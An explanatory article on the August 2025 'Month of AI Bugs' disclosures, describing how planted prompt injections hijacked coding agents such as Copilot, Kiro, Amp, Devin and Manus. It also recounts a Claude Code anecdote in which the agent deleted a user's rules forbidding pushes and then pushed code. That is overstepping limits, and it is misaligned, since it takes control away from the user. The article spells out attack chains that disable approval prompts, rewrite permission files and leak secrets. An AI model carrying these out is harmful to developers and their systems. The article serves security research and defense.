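# The Month of AI Bugs: the August 2025 disclosures against AI coding agents

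## What the Month of AI Bugs was and how its tests worked

The Month of AI Bugs was a series of 29 write-ups on security flaws in AI coding agents and related tools. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published them on his blog, Embrace the Red, one a day from August 1 to 29, 2025. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code, runs commands and uses other tools to complete a software task. It needs access to a developer's files, and often to passwords, access tokens and the internet. Rehberger's posts showed how an outsider could misuse this access in one product after another by placing text where the agent would read it.

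Rehberger has worked in red teaming, the practice of attacking an organization's systems on its behalf to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. According to his *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, he set up a red team in Microsoft's Azure Data group, built another at Uber and then became Red Team Director at Electronic Arts.

The campaign's website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), said the aim was to raise awareness of the flaws and of the danger of relying too heavily on a language model's output. The campaign also aimed to expose vendors that did not respond to reports, in the hope that publicity would make them act. The site demanded that the whole industry ship fixes sooner after receiving reports, because attackers now have AI too.

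Rehberger used coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or after an agreed or customary period, often 90 days. The software developer Simon Willison reviewed the first 15 posts in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) and notes that each one describes this process. Some vendors had fixed the flaw by the time the post appeared, while others had not fixed it before the period ended.

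The format dates from July 2006, when HD Moore, the creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, published one web browser flaw a day under the name Month of Browser Bugs. The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006) reported that Moore had first warned software makers about fuzzers, programs that feed an application altered data until it misbehaves, and went public because the response seemed slow. Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer had most of the flaws, replied that reporting directly to the vendor serves everyone best. Similar months on operating system kernels, Apple software and the PHP programming language followed within a year. Moore chose examples that stopped short of a direct path to running code on a victim's machine. Rehberger did not limit himself in this way, and several of his posts show attacks that run code on the victim's machine.

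### What the posts covered

Most of the posts report either data exfiltration, which sends private data to someone who should not have it, or remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs of their choice on the victim's machine. A few posts concern MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A command in a settings file starts a local MCP server. The table follows the list in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, the post that closed the campaign.

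| Product | What it is | Posts | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Code editor with a built-in agent | 4 | Leaked secrets, persistent memory, hidden instructions, missing controls on MCP tools |
| Amp | Coding agent for editors and the command line | 3 | Command execution, hidden instructions, leak through images |
| Devin | Cloud coding agent from Cognition | 3 | Takeover of its machine, leaked secrets, ports opened to the internet |
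| Google Jules | Cloud coding agent | 3 | Data leaks, remote control, hidden instructions |
| Amazon Q Developer | Coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 3 | Leaked secrets, remote code execution, hidden instructions |
| OpenHands | Coding agent, formerly OpenDevin | 2 | Leaked access tokens, remote code execution |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's chatbot | 1 | Leak of chat history and memories |
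| ChatGPT Codex | OpenAI's cloud coding agent | 1 | Remote control |
| Filesystem MCP server | Anthropic's add-on for file access | 1 | Access outside the permitted folders |
| Cursor | Code editor with a built-in agent | 1 | Leak through diagrams |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's coding agent | 1 | Leak through domain name lookups |
| GitHub Copilot | Coding assistant, tested in the editor VS Code | 1 | Remote code execution |
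| Deep research agents | Assistants that search sources and write reports | 1 | Data leaks |
| Manus | General-purpose cloud agent | 1 | Internal server opened to the internet |
| AWS Kiro | Code editor with a built-in agent | 1 | Code execution |
| Cline | Coding agent that runs inside an editor | 1 | Data leak |
| AgentHopper | Rehberger's closing demonstration | 1 | A test virus that spreads through coding agents |

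Some of the flaws also have a CVE, a public identifier for a known software vulnerability; the one in Claude Code is CVE-2025-55284.

The number of posts per product is a poor guide to how safe each product was, because it depends on where one researcher spent his time. The same question came up in 2006, when *A Month of Browser Bugs* (Schneier, 2006) counted 25 of Moore's 31 flaws in Internet Explorer. A reader asked whether researchers had looked harder at the most popular browser. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that this was almost certainly true and said the figures could not be used to rank the browsers. He concluded that coding standards across the industry were bad enough to make flaws this common.

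Grouping the agents by where they run is more useful than counting them. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides of a December 2025 talk, lists Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Amazon Q, Kiro and Amp as local agents, and Codex, Jules, Devin and OpenHands as cloud agents. A hijacked local agent puts the developer's own computer at risk, while a hijacked cloud agent, which often works with nobody watching, endangers a remote machine and any code and keys the developer has given it.

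### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. Everything else an agent does is the work of an ordinary program around the model, which developers call the harness. Claude Code, for instance, is a harness, and the model inside it is one of Anthropic's Claude models. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, and the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* describe the same loop. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a crash that someone has reported in a GitHub issue, a public bug report on the code-hosting site GitHub:

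1. The harness sends the model one long text. It begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. The system prompt lists the available tools and the format for requesting them. The developer's request comes after it.
2. The model writes a reply that contains a request for a tool. A tool is a function the model can call, such as reading a file, running a shell command or opening a web page. Here the model would probably ask to open the issue.
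3. The harness picks the request out of the reply and checks it against its rules. It may run the tool at once, refuse, or show an approval prompt, which is a request that the user confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Security researchers also call this a human in the loop.
4. The operating system or an outside service does the actual work. The harness adds the output to the text and sends the whole of it back to the model, which chooses the next step.

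The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. Nothing on the machine changes until the harness acts in step 3, so a fixed rule at that step can stop a bad request regardless of what the model has written.

But one request from the user can set off many commands. In an example from the UT Austin slides, a developer types a two-sentence instruction and the agent starts six processes. Willison calls Claude Code's default of asking about almost every command tedious, and says the interruptions make agents much less effective at working through a problem by trial and error. Vendors therefore relax the approval requirement. One way is an allowlist, a list of commands, domains or folders that the agent may use without asking. Another is auto-approval, a setting or default under which the agent acts without an approval prompt. Both save the developer time by removing a check,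 and many of the flaws Rehberger found were in places where that check had been removed.

### Why instructions and data get mixed

The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the entire conversation on each loop. By the second loop in the example above, the conversation includes the vendor's system prompt, the developer's request and what someone wrote in the GitHub issue. Labels separate these parts, but the labels are also just text. In Willison's simplified illustration of the format, the result of a tool call comes back in a turn labelled as the user's.

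Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as a code comment, web page or GitHub issue. The model then follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system or contact with the victim, only a place to leave text that the agent is likely to open. Embrace the Red's *Claude Code* lists source files, web searches, MCP servers and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) as possible sources of these instructions. Willison adds bug reports that a developer pastes in and automated messages from Slack or Discord.

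People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's rules. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection, which harms the user's own data or machine. Willison (2025) stresses the distinction in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* because developers who miss it tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

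In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that a better model could simply learn to ignore instructions from strangers. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterized queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, including both instructions and data.

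Developers can train models to prioritize the system prompt, or can mark outside material as data, and these measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, so some risk will always remain. Willison similarly argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would get a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can rephrase and try again without limit.

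If that is right, an agent's safety depends much more on what a hijacked model can do than on how rarely it is hijacked. Rehberger took this view throughout his campaign, assuming that injection would succeed and looking for what could happen next.

### The AI Kill Chain and the lethal trifecta

Two patterns describe what comes after. The AI Kill Chain is Rehberger's name for a sequence of three steps, which he sets out in Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*:

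- Prompt injection: outside text takes over the model's instructions.
- Confused deputy: the agent misuses its authority on the attacker's behalf. The phrase is an old security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.
- Automatic tool invocation: the harness carries out the resulting tool call, and nobody approves it.

Willison's lethal trifecta, which inspired the Kill Chain, is three capabilities in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker's instructions in the untrusted content can make it read a secret and send it to the attacker. Each capability is ordinary and useful by itself, and a single tool can supply several. An email tool, for example, reads private messages, receives text from any stranger who writes to the address, and may be able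 to send mail.

One of Rehberger's cases contains both the Kill Chain, which ends in an action that nobody approved, and the trifecta, which ends in a data leak. Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes how he put instructions into a PDF file and had Manus read it. Manus works on its own cloud machine, where a browser-based code editor runs behind a password. It also had a tool for opening the machine's ports to the internet. Manus completed the Kill Chain when it followed the PDF's instructions and opened the editor's port without asking anyone.

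An attacker would still have needed the new public address and the password. Rehberger found two ways to leak them, because Manus could browse to any website and would also load images from any website. Either method could send out information inside a URL. He used Manus's browser to send himself the address and password, then logged in and gained control of the machine.

Other attacks fit only one of the two patterns. If an injected instruction makes an agent on an empty test machine download and run a stranger's program, the Kill Chain is complete even though there was no private data to steal, which the trifecta requires. Willison points out that data can also leave through a link the user clicks. In that case the trifecta is complete but the Kill Chain is not, because a person took the last step and no tool ran automatically.

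The distinction matters mainly for repairs. Breaking the trifecta requires removing one of the three capabilities, which is what Willison advises users who assemble their own sets of tools to do. Breaking the Kill Chain requires checking the action in a way the model cannot influence. For Devin, Rehberger recommended what he calls out-of-band validation, in which the user approves a sensitive operation through a step outside the chat, so that nothing the model writes can count as consent. A vendor can fix one problem and leave the other open. For example, blocking unknown websites stops many leaks but does not prevent an agent from deleting a folder.

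### How Rehberger looked for flaws

Rehberger's posts describe much the same testing routine for each product, and anyone could use it as a list of questions when reviewing an agent.

Rehberger usually began with the system prompt, to see which tools it lists. Vendors do not show this text to users, but the model receives it as input and will often reproduce it. He then looked for the tools that an attacker could use to do the most harm. He found Devin's port-opening tool this way. The system prompt gives the tool a harmless purpose, letting a user try out a website that Devin has built, but Devin was not designed to require the user's consent before using it.

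Next, Rehberger looked at which tools run without approval. In Claude Code, reading files inside the project never required permission, but shell commands normally did. During ordinary use, he noticed a shell command that ran without a prompt and inferred that Claude Code had a list of exceptions. He found this allowlist in the program's source code and asked Claude which entries an attacker could misuse. Claude identified several. Rehberger writes that he commonly uses AI this way to speed up code reviews.

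It matters which files an agent can write to, because agents keep their own settings in files. If an agent can write to those files without asking, an injected instruction can have it switch on auto-approval, or add an MCP server whose start command runs a program the attacker chooses. This is configuration self-modification, in which an agent edits the files that hold its own permissions or start its own tools. A reviewer who considers only the tools' names will probably miss this risk, because file editing looks harmless on a list of tools.

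Finally, the review has to establish what can reach the network. Browsers and shell commands are the obvious routes, and Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. Looking up a domain name or fetching an image in a reply from an outside server also sends a request that can carry data. The review therefore has to cover the whole program, including the window that displays the model's answers, rather than just the tools the model can call.

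Together, the answers describe a path from text that an outsider can write to harm that nobody has to approve. Rehberger then demonstrated that path. He planted instructions in a source file, web page, document or GitHub issue, gave the agent an everyday task that would lead it to them, and recorded what happened.

### What counted as proof

Security researchers customarily prove remote code execution by making the victim's machine open its calculator. This does no damage, and an attacker who can start the calculator can start any other program. Rehberger also used a more demanding test. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how he paid for a month's access to Devin and set up a control server, which intruders use to direct compromised computers. He asked Devin to look into a GitHub issue. The issue led Devin to a website he controlled, where it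 downloaded and ran a program. The program connected to the control server and gave Rehberger a remote command line on Devin's machine. He calls an agent in this state a ZombAI.

To prove data exfiltration, Rehberger showed that the data had reached a server he controlled. In the Manus case, his web server's log recorded the address and password, and in the Claude Code case, his server received a secret from a test file as part of a domain name lookup. Such evidence leaves little room to argue that the flaw was theoretical or that the model had only said it would do something harmful.

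### Limits of the design

One trial is enough to establish whether the harness lets a certain command run without approval in a given version of the product, because fixed rules decide this. Measuring how often the model obeys the planted text takes repeated trials, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. The posts are mostly single demonstrations, without success rates. Claude and Devin both refused some of Rehberger's early attempts, and he revised them until one worked, but he does not report how many failed. He writes that attacks on agents often succeeded on the first try once an agent had reached a website he controlled, but this is an experienced tester's impression and he gives no count to support it.

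Later researchers measured how often such attacks succeed. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes an automated test of Cursor and GitHub Copilot on five real codebases, in which a poisoned file of coding rules accompanied an ordinary task. It reports success rates between 41% and 84% across 314 attack texts, judged by the commands the assistants actually ran. The attacks therefore worked repeatedly on products of that generation, though not every time.

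Tests of newer agents show how much the success rate depends on the set-up. In one experiment, *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks planted in code repositories, had agents run a project's tests when a test file contained the injection. With a plainly worded request, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of runs against OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 11.8% against OpenCode, a different harness with the same model, and in 12.5% against Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to prepare a project for use, the attack succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 in 17.5% to 37.5% of runs, depending only on how the user phrased the request. A single demonstration cannot reveal this variation, so Rehberger's posts do not support a claim that one agent was easier to hijack than another.

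The posts also do not show what share of the agents and features Rehberger examined had flaws, because they do not list the ones he found sound.

Each result applies to the version tested. Rehberger tested Devin in April 2025 and published in August, warning that Cognition might have added tools and integrations in the meantime. Vendors have also changed their defaults since then, and not always to require more confirmation from the user. Willison records in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the user no longer confirms each action. A reader who wants to know whether a current agent is safe would have to apply the review questions to it again.

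## Agents that could rewrite their own permission settings

GitHub Copilot, Amp and AWS Kiro normally asked the developer before running a shell command, but not before writing a file, even one that held their own permissions. All three were therefore open to configuration self-modification, in which an injected instruction makes the agent loosen its permissions and then run the attacker's program without asking for approval at either step.

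Vendors had a sensible reason to let agents write files freely. Writing files is most of what a coding agent does, and a developer can usually review an edit and undo it, but can't take back a password that a command has already sent out. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, applied this reasoning. Each tool can have its own confirmation message. Tools with serious consequences, such as the one that installs extensions, always show it, while the tool that reads files runs immediately.

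The check therefore depended mainly on which tool the model requested and did not distinguish between files. The same tool can edit a web page's text or the editor's own security settings, but only a change to the settings affects what the agent is allowed to do next.

### GitHub Copilot, step by step

Embrace the Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger found the flaw. While using Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, he noticed that it created and changed files in the workspace (the project folder open in the editor) without asking, and saved the changes straight to disk. He then looked for VS Code features that depend on settings stored in the workspace, and quickly found one that turns off every confirmation, which developers call YOLO mode ("you only live once"). The feature was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it, and it worked on Windows, macOS and Linux.

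The attack moves the editor through five states:

1. Confirmations are on, and Copilot would ask before running a shell command. The developer asks a question about a source file that contains the planted instructions.
2. The model follows the instructions and requests an edit to the workspace's settings file. The harness treats this as an ordinary edit and writes it to disk. If the project has no settings file yet, the edit creates one. The developer has not reviewed anything so far.
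3. VS Code detects the changed file and loads the new settings at once. Confirmations are now off, although the developer has not touched any control.
4. The model requests a shell command. The harness consults its rules, and under the new settings no command needs a prompt.
5. The command runs with the developer's own privileges. Rehberger first opened the calculator and then had Copilot download malware and connect to a remote control server.

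The mistake happens in the second state, when the harness accepts new settings from the model as if the developer had chosen them. By the fourth state, the harness is working correctly by following those settings.

VS Code showed the developer every edit, with buttons to keep or undo it. A GitHub researcher who assessed the Copilot extension explains in GitHub's account that these buttons appear only after the editor has changed the file on disk. "Keep" therefore does nothing, and any program that watches the file may already have acted on the new contents. "Undo" restores the old text but cannot reverse a command that ran in the meantime. Microsoft had chosen to save edits automatically because the agent builds up its changes step by step across several files.

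The same researcher tested a variant with a planted GitHub issue. When asked about the issue, Copilot changed the start command of an MCP server in the user's own settings file. VS Code reloaded the file, and the calculator opened before the researcher could respond. GitHub considers this attack easier to spot than the data leaks from the same review because the changed file appears in the interface, but by the time a developer sees the change, the command has already run.

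A better-trained model would have helped only a little. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all followed instructions from tool output in the researcher's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to have the most thorough training against such attacks, but the researcher could still trick it reliably. VS Code also set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to zero. This suits coding, but it makes an attack that has worked once tend to work again.

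The flaw was not hard to find. Besides Rehberger and GitHub's researcher, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported it, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel.

### What the official record covers

Microsoft gave CVE-2025-53773 a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high, according to the official record in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The record's title names GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, and the only affected product it lists is Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14, in releases before 17.14.12.

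Visual Studio and VS Code are separate programs. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which isn't on the record's list of affected products. A company that checks its software against the record would know to update Visual Studio but might conclude that its VS Code users didn't need to do anything. Rehberger writes that Microsoft's August updates fixed the flaw, but he doesn't explain what they changed in VS Code, and the record has no details either. The changes that Microsoft and GitHub did describe are covered below with the other fixes.

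### Two routes from an edited file to a running program

Amp and Kiro had the same weakness but stored their permissions in different places. Amp, then made by Sourcegraph, kept them in the user's VS Code settings, outside any project. In Embrace the Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger calls this a generally good approach, because most agents can write only inside the project folder. Amp could write outside it, again without approval, so the location gave no protection.

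Kiro kept its allowlist of shell commands in the workspace, where any agent that can edit the project can change it. Rehberger ran his tests on Kiro on the day AWS released it. According to Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro*, Kiro wrote to its own settings without asking for approval, as Copilot had.

In both products he showed two ways to get from an edited file to a running program. One is to add commands to the allowlist. The agent then needs two tool calls, one to edit the file and one to run the command. The harness still checks the command but allows it because it is on the list. In Kiro, a single wildcard entry approved everything, with much the same effect as Copilot's YOLO mode.

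The other way is to add an MCP server whose start command launches the attacker's program. Amp and Kiro started a new server as soon as they saved the file. The model never had to request a shell command, so the approval rules for shell commands did not apply. Even an agent with no shell tool could be vulnerable to this attack if it could edit the file.

A vendor that protects only the allowlist has therefore fixed only half of the problem. Other files may need protection too. When Microsoft asked Rehberger for more information about Copilot, he pointed to the file where VS Code keeps a project's tasks, which are commands the editor runs for the developer. The agent could also write to that file, and the same file mattered again in Kiro the following year.

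AWS and Rehberger disagree about what access the Kiro attack requires. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), an AWS security bulletin, states that the attacker needs local system access to inject the instructions, while Rehberger describes a remote attacker who controls some of the data Kiro processes. His demonstration used a comment in a local source file, but he notes that the same text could come from an uploaded image or an MCP server's reply. His description seems more accurate, because although the file that changes is on the developer's machine, the attacker only has to get text into something Kiro will read.

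Rehberger is also "pretty convinced" that agents will exploit flaws like these on their own, without an attacker. He argues that agents can read their own documentation and could learn from it how to allowlist a blocked command they need to finish a task.

*Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, a blog post by lpci, describes a similar case. lpci had set two rules that forbade Claude Code to push code (upload it to a shared repository). The model said it would remove both rules so that permission prompts would appear instead. It edited the settings file, immediately pushed code to two repositories, and then offered to restore the rules. This is a single anecdote about a helpful agent that poorly understood what the rules were for, but it shows that the ability to edit permissions is a hazard even when nobody has planted malicious instructions.

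### When one agent edits another agent's settings

At the end of his Copilot post, Rehberger raised the possibility that an agent that cannot change its own settings could still change another agent's. Developers often use several agents on the same project, and each tends to keep its configuration in the project folder. One agent could therefore add commands to another's allowlist or give it a new MCP server.

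Rehberger returned to the idea in September 2025, calling it Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation. Willison (2025) explains that well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings by then, but that running several agents in the same environment makes the attack possible again. Rehberger describes how one agent could loosen another's restrictions, and the second could then loosen the first's. He considered the attack practical with the tools and default settings of the time.

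The problem remained six months later. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) describes several weeks of experiments with Claude Code and Codex on Linux. Both agents usually refused to weaken their own settings. Codex also ran in a sandbox, which limited the files and networks it could reach and made its own configuration folder read-only. Kaplan still got each agent to weaken the other's settings.

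Neither protection covered another agent's configuration. The models had learned to treat their own configuration as sensitive, but not another product's. The sandbox protected one agent's folder and left the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's files. No vendor had made an obvious mistake, since each had protected its own product and none was responsible for the whole project folder.

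The harm is also delayed, because the second agent loads the altered settings only when the developer next starts it, perhaps days later. By then the developer may be working on something unrelated, and the session where the damage occurs may not contain the attacker's text at all.

Kaplan gives no success rates, so the experiments show that the attack is possible but not how often it works. They also suggest that refusals are a weak defence. Two minor versions earlier, Codex had rewritten its own settings without refusing, and Kaplan points out that a refusal depends on the model's judgement, which jailbreaking can change.

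As a partial remedy, Kaplan recommends centrally managed settings. Claude Code and Codex both let an administrator set machine-wide permissions that project settings cannot override. But neither product came with such restrictions in place. An administrator has to set them up separately for every agent that might handle untrusted code, and missing even one leaves an opening.

### What each repair leaves exposed

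To address the Copilot flaw, VS Code added a confirmation step before the agent edits certain files. VS Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists this step among the release's security features, and users can set file patterns to choose which files require it (GitHub, 2025). The same release gave the setting that turns off all confirmations a clearer name and a warning, according to Neowin's *Visual Studio Code adds auto model selection and new safety features*.

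Microsoft's fix makes VS Code ask the developer before it saves an agent's edits to a selected group of files. This addresses Rehberger's attack because the prompt now comes before the settings change. VS Code still saves most edits first and lets the developer review them later. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, pending edits are already on disk, and a developer who runs the program or its tests will run the changed files. A harmful edit to an ordinary source file or build script can therefore still take effect as soon as someone runs it.

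The confirmation also applies only to supported editing tools. An agent can change a file by other means, such as a shell command or an MCP tool, and according to VS Code's documentation, the confirmation does not guard against every such change. Users can bypass it by allowing all actions or saving an approval for the file. Someone also has to decide which files count as sensitive, and if the list covers the settings file but omits the tasks file, an agent can edit the tasks file without confirmation.

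VS Code separately checks for shell commands that write outside the workspace, but its *Manage approvals and permissions* describes this detection as limited and calls automatic approval of shell commands "not a security boundary". For stronger protection, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach even after the user has approved them. The sandbox covers shell commands but not every tool.

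AWS also fixed Kiro by adding a confirmation prompt, but only in Supervised mode, where the developer reviews the agent's changes. AWS acknowledged that the attack also worked in Autopilot mode, where the agent works largely by itself, but the fix in version 0.1.42 required confirmation only in Supervised mode, so Autopilot users did not get the new prompt. This exception was large by the following year, when *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) reported that Autopilot was the default for trusted workspaces.

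Another fix stops the agent from writing outside the workspace. GitHub reports that VS Code adopted this rule. It would have stopped the Amp attack, and it stops the GitHub researcher's attack on the user's MCP settings. It doesn't protect settings inside the workspace, where Rehberger found the switch for YOLO mode.

The rule also works only if the program correctly identifies where the workspace ends. A project can contain a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut that looks like a local file but leads somewhere else on the disk. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that the software behind Amazon Q Developer did not check whether such a link led outside the trusted folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), this could allow file writes beyond the workspace.

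Rehberger recommended to AWS that Kiro move sensitive options, such as the command allowlist, from the project to the user's profile. Unlike a prompt, this would also stop a downloaded project from bringing its own permissions. But it would not protect the settings from an agent that can write to the profile, as Amp could.

Moving the permission settings out of the project does little if the agent can write anywhere, and a ban on writing outside the project does not protect settings kept inside it. A vendor that takes both measures has a rule that holds regardless of what the model has been persuaded to do. The confirmation prompt is still useful for files that have to stay in the project, such as tasks the whole team shares, but it relies on a developer reading the prompt and understanding what the change would do.

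Rehberger also made a stricter recommendation to AWS, that Kiro should write nothing to disk until the developer has approved it. Many other editors did this by showing the proposed change first. This would cover every file without needing a list of sensitive ones, but the agent would have to stop at each edit, and a developer who has approved many harmless changes in a row may not look closely at the next one.

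### How the pattern returned in 2026

Researchers and AWS disclosed at least four related flaws in Kiro and Amazon Q Developer in 2026. In two, the agent edited a dangerous file, as in 2025. In the other two, the attacker supplied the file as part of a project, and the agent only had to open it.

| Flaw | Who wrote the dangerous file | Where it was | When the program started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, 2025, allowlist route | The agent | Workspace settings | When the agent next requested a command |
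| Kiro, CVE-2026-10591 | The agent | Task file in the workspace | When the developer next opened the folder |
| Kiro, Intezer's finding | The agent | MCP settings in the user's home folder | When Kiro reloaded the file |
| Kiro, CVE-2026-4295 | The attacker | Project folder | When the developer opened the project |
| Amazon Q, CVE-2026-12957 | The attacker | MCP settings in the project | When the developer opened the project and activated Amazon Q |

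CVE-2026-10591 involves the type of file that Rehberger had mentioned to Microsoft. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, found that Kiro could create a task file in the workspace without approval. Kiro inherits VS Code's ability to run a task automatically when someone opens the folder, so the attacker's command would run the next time the developer opened it.

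Editors based on VS Code have a defence called workspace trust, which asks the developer whether to trust a folder before anything in it may run. Kalendarov and colleagues point out that the developer answers only once. An injection can arrive later, and Kiro raised no further alert when its own agent then changed the files. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient restrictions on the file-writing tool. From version 0.11, Kiro asks for approval before changing such files.

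The Copilot and Kiro flaws both let planted text run a program on the developer's machine, but Copilot's is scored 7.8 and Kiro's, CVE-2026-10591, is scored 8.8 (GCVE, 2026). The base scores differ in only one component, because Microsoft classed the attack as local and Amazon classed it as coming over a network. The gap therefore reflects a scoring choice and isn't evidence that Kiro's flaw did more damage. Amazon's record is more helpful about the cause. It lists the flaw under wrong permissions on a critical resource, while Microsoft's lists Copilot's under command injection, which would lead a programmer to clean up commands rather than protect the file.

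#### Intezer's finding in Kiro

Nicole Fishbein of the security company Intezer, working with Eran Segal of Kodem Security, published another Kiro flaw in July 2026. Kiro protected some files but not its list of MCP servers in the user's home folder, so the agent could rewrite that list without approval. Kiro then reloaded the list and started the servers on it.

In the demonstration, the researchers hid instructions in a web page as tiny white text. The developer approved a routine request to fetch the page. Kiro then added a server to its own list, and the server began sending the computer's name, the user's name and the operating system to an address the researchers chose.

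This flaw involved a file in the user's home folder, whereas Rehberger's allowlist attack used one in the workspace, so keeping permissions out of the project would not have helped. In this respect it resembles Amp's flaw more than Kiro's earlier one. It also repeats the timing mistake that made Copilot's "keep or undo" useless. Kiro sometimes warned that the MCP settings had changed and asked for approval, but it reloaded them whatever the user answered.

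Fishbein reports that the attack worked within one or two attempts on the tested versions, 0.9.2 and 0.10.16. In the demonstration, the developer asked Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions, which probably made the model more willing to obey the hidden text. Fishbein argues that asking for a summary would also expose the user, but the published demonstration does not measure how often that would succeed. However the request was worded, Kiro wrote and reloaded the file without asking for approval. Fishbein confirmed that version 0.11.130 no longer has the flaw.

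#### Wiz's finding in Amazon Q

The cloud security company Wiz found that Amazon Q read a list of MCP servers from the open project and started them (CVE-2026-12957, described in *MCP Auto-Execution*). An attacker could put such a list in a repository and wait for a developer to clone the repository to their own machine. The attack required no prompt injection and no edits by the agent, because the harness ran the attacker's command by itself.

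A confirmation prompt before sensitive edits would not have helped here, because nobody made an edit, and neither would a model that resisted every injection. The defence has to apply when a settings file causes a program to run.

Amazon Q also passed the developer's entire environment to these servers. For someone who works with cloud services, this usually includes access keys and login tokens. Wiz's test file used the developer's active AWS session to look up the account's identity and sent the result to an outside server. An attacker could have done anything the developer's account allowed, which might include changing systems that customers rely on. The Hacker News gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and notes that Amazon's plugins for VS Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio all contained the affected component.

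Wiz and AWS differ on how much the developer had to do. Wiz writes that opening the folder and activating Amazon Q was enough, with no workspace trust check. AWS maintains that the user first had to trust the workspace when prompted. Even on AWS's account, the developer had agreed to trust a folder without seeing the command before it ran. Amazon Q now shows a prompt for the servers themselves, so the developer can inspect and reject the command. Wiz also advises giving such programs only the parts of the environment they need, but it does not report that Amazon changed this.

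Other products had flaws of both kinds. CVE-2025-59536 in Claude Code and CVE-2025-54136 in Cursor involved MCP settings that came with a project, as in Amazon Q. In Windsurf's CVE-2026-30615, text from an attacker led to a rewrite of the local MCP settings, which is much closer to what Rehberger had found. AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026) covers CVE-2026-4295, in which Kiro ran code when a user opened a malicious project. The two kinds can also combine. If a hijacked agent writes a harmful settings file and commits it to a shared repository, the next developer who clones that repository gets a malicious project. Rehberger's AgentHopper demonstration built on this kind of spread.

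Vendors have not agreed on how much consent a project's settings should require. According to VS Code's current security guide, once a developer trusts a project, the MCP servers it defines can start without a separate prompt. Amazon removed closely similar behaviour from Amazon Q, according to AWS's account of the flaw. The VS Code guide instead advises developers to open an unfamiliar project in a restricted mode and read the commands in its settings files before trusting it.

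## Commands that ran without approval because they were classed as harmless

Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer came with shell commands that they could run without asking, so unlike Copilot and Kiro, they did not have to rewrite their settings first. Anthropic and AWS had approved these commands in advance because they looked harmless, but several could send a developer's secrets to a stranger, and one could start any program on the machine.

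Vendors approve commands in advance to reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code runs a few safe commands without asking, because constant clicking slows development and leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve.

In Anthropic's usage data, people approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably legitimate, so the approvals weren't necessarily careless, but someone who approves so many prompts could easily miss one that came from an attacker. Approving harmless commands in advance leaves fewer prompts to review, which can improve security as well as convenience, provided that the commands really are harmless.

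In the simplest check, the harness looks up the name of the program that the model has asked to run in a list. If the name is there, the command runs, and if not, the developer sees a prompt. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an October 2025 analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, illustrates this with a list of six common programs and a loop that compares names. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) No model takes part in the comparison, so planted text can't override it. But the check ignores the arguments that usually follow the name, such as file names, search terms and options that change what the program does.

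### Claude Code's lookup commands

The commands Claude Code ran without approval included four network tools: ping, nslookup, host and dig. Ping tests whether another computer responds, and the other three look up information about a domain name. Developers use them to diagnose connection problems, and none of them changes a file.

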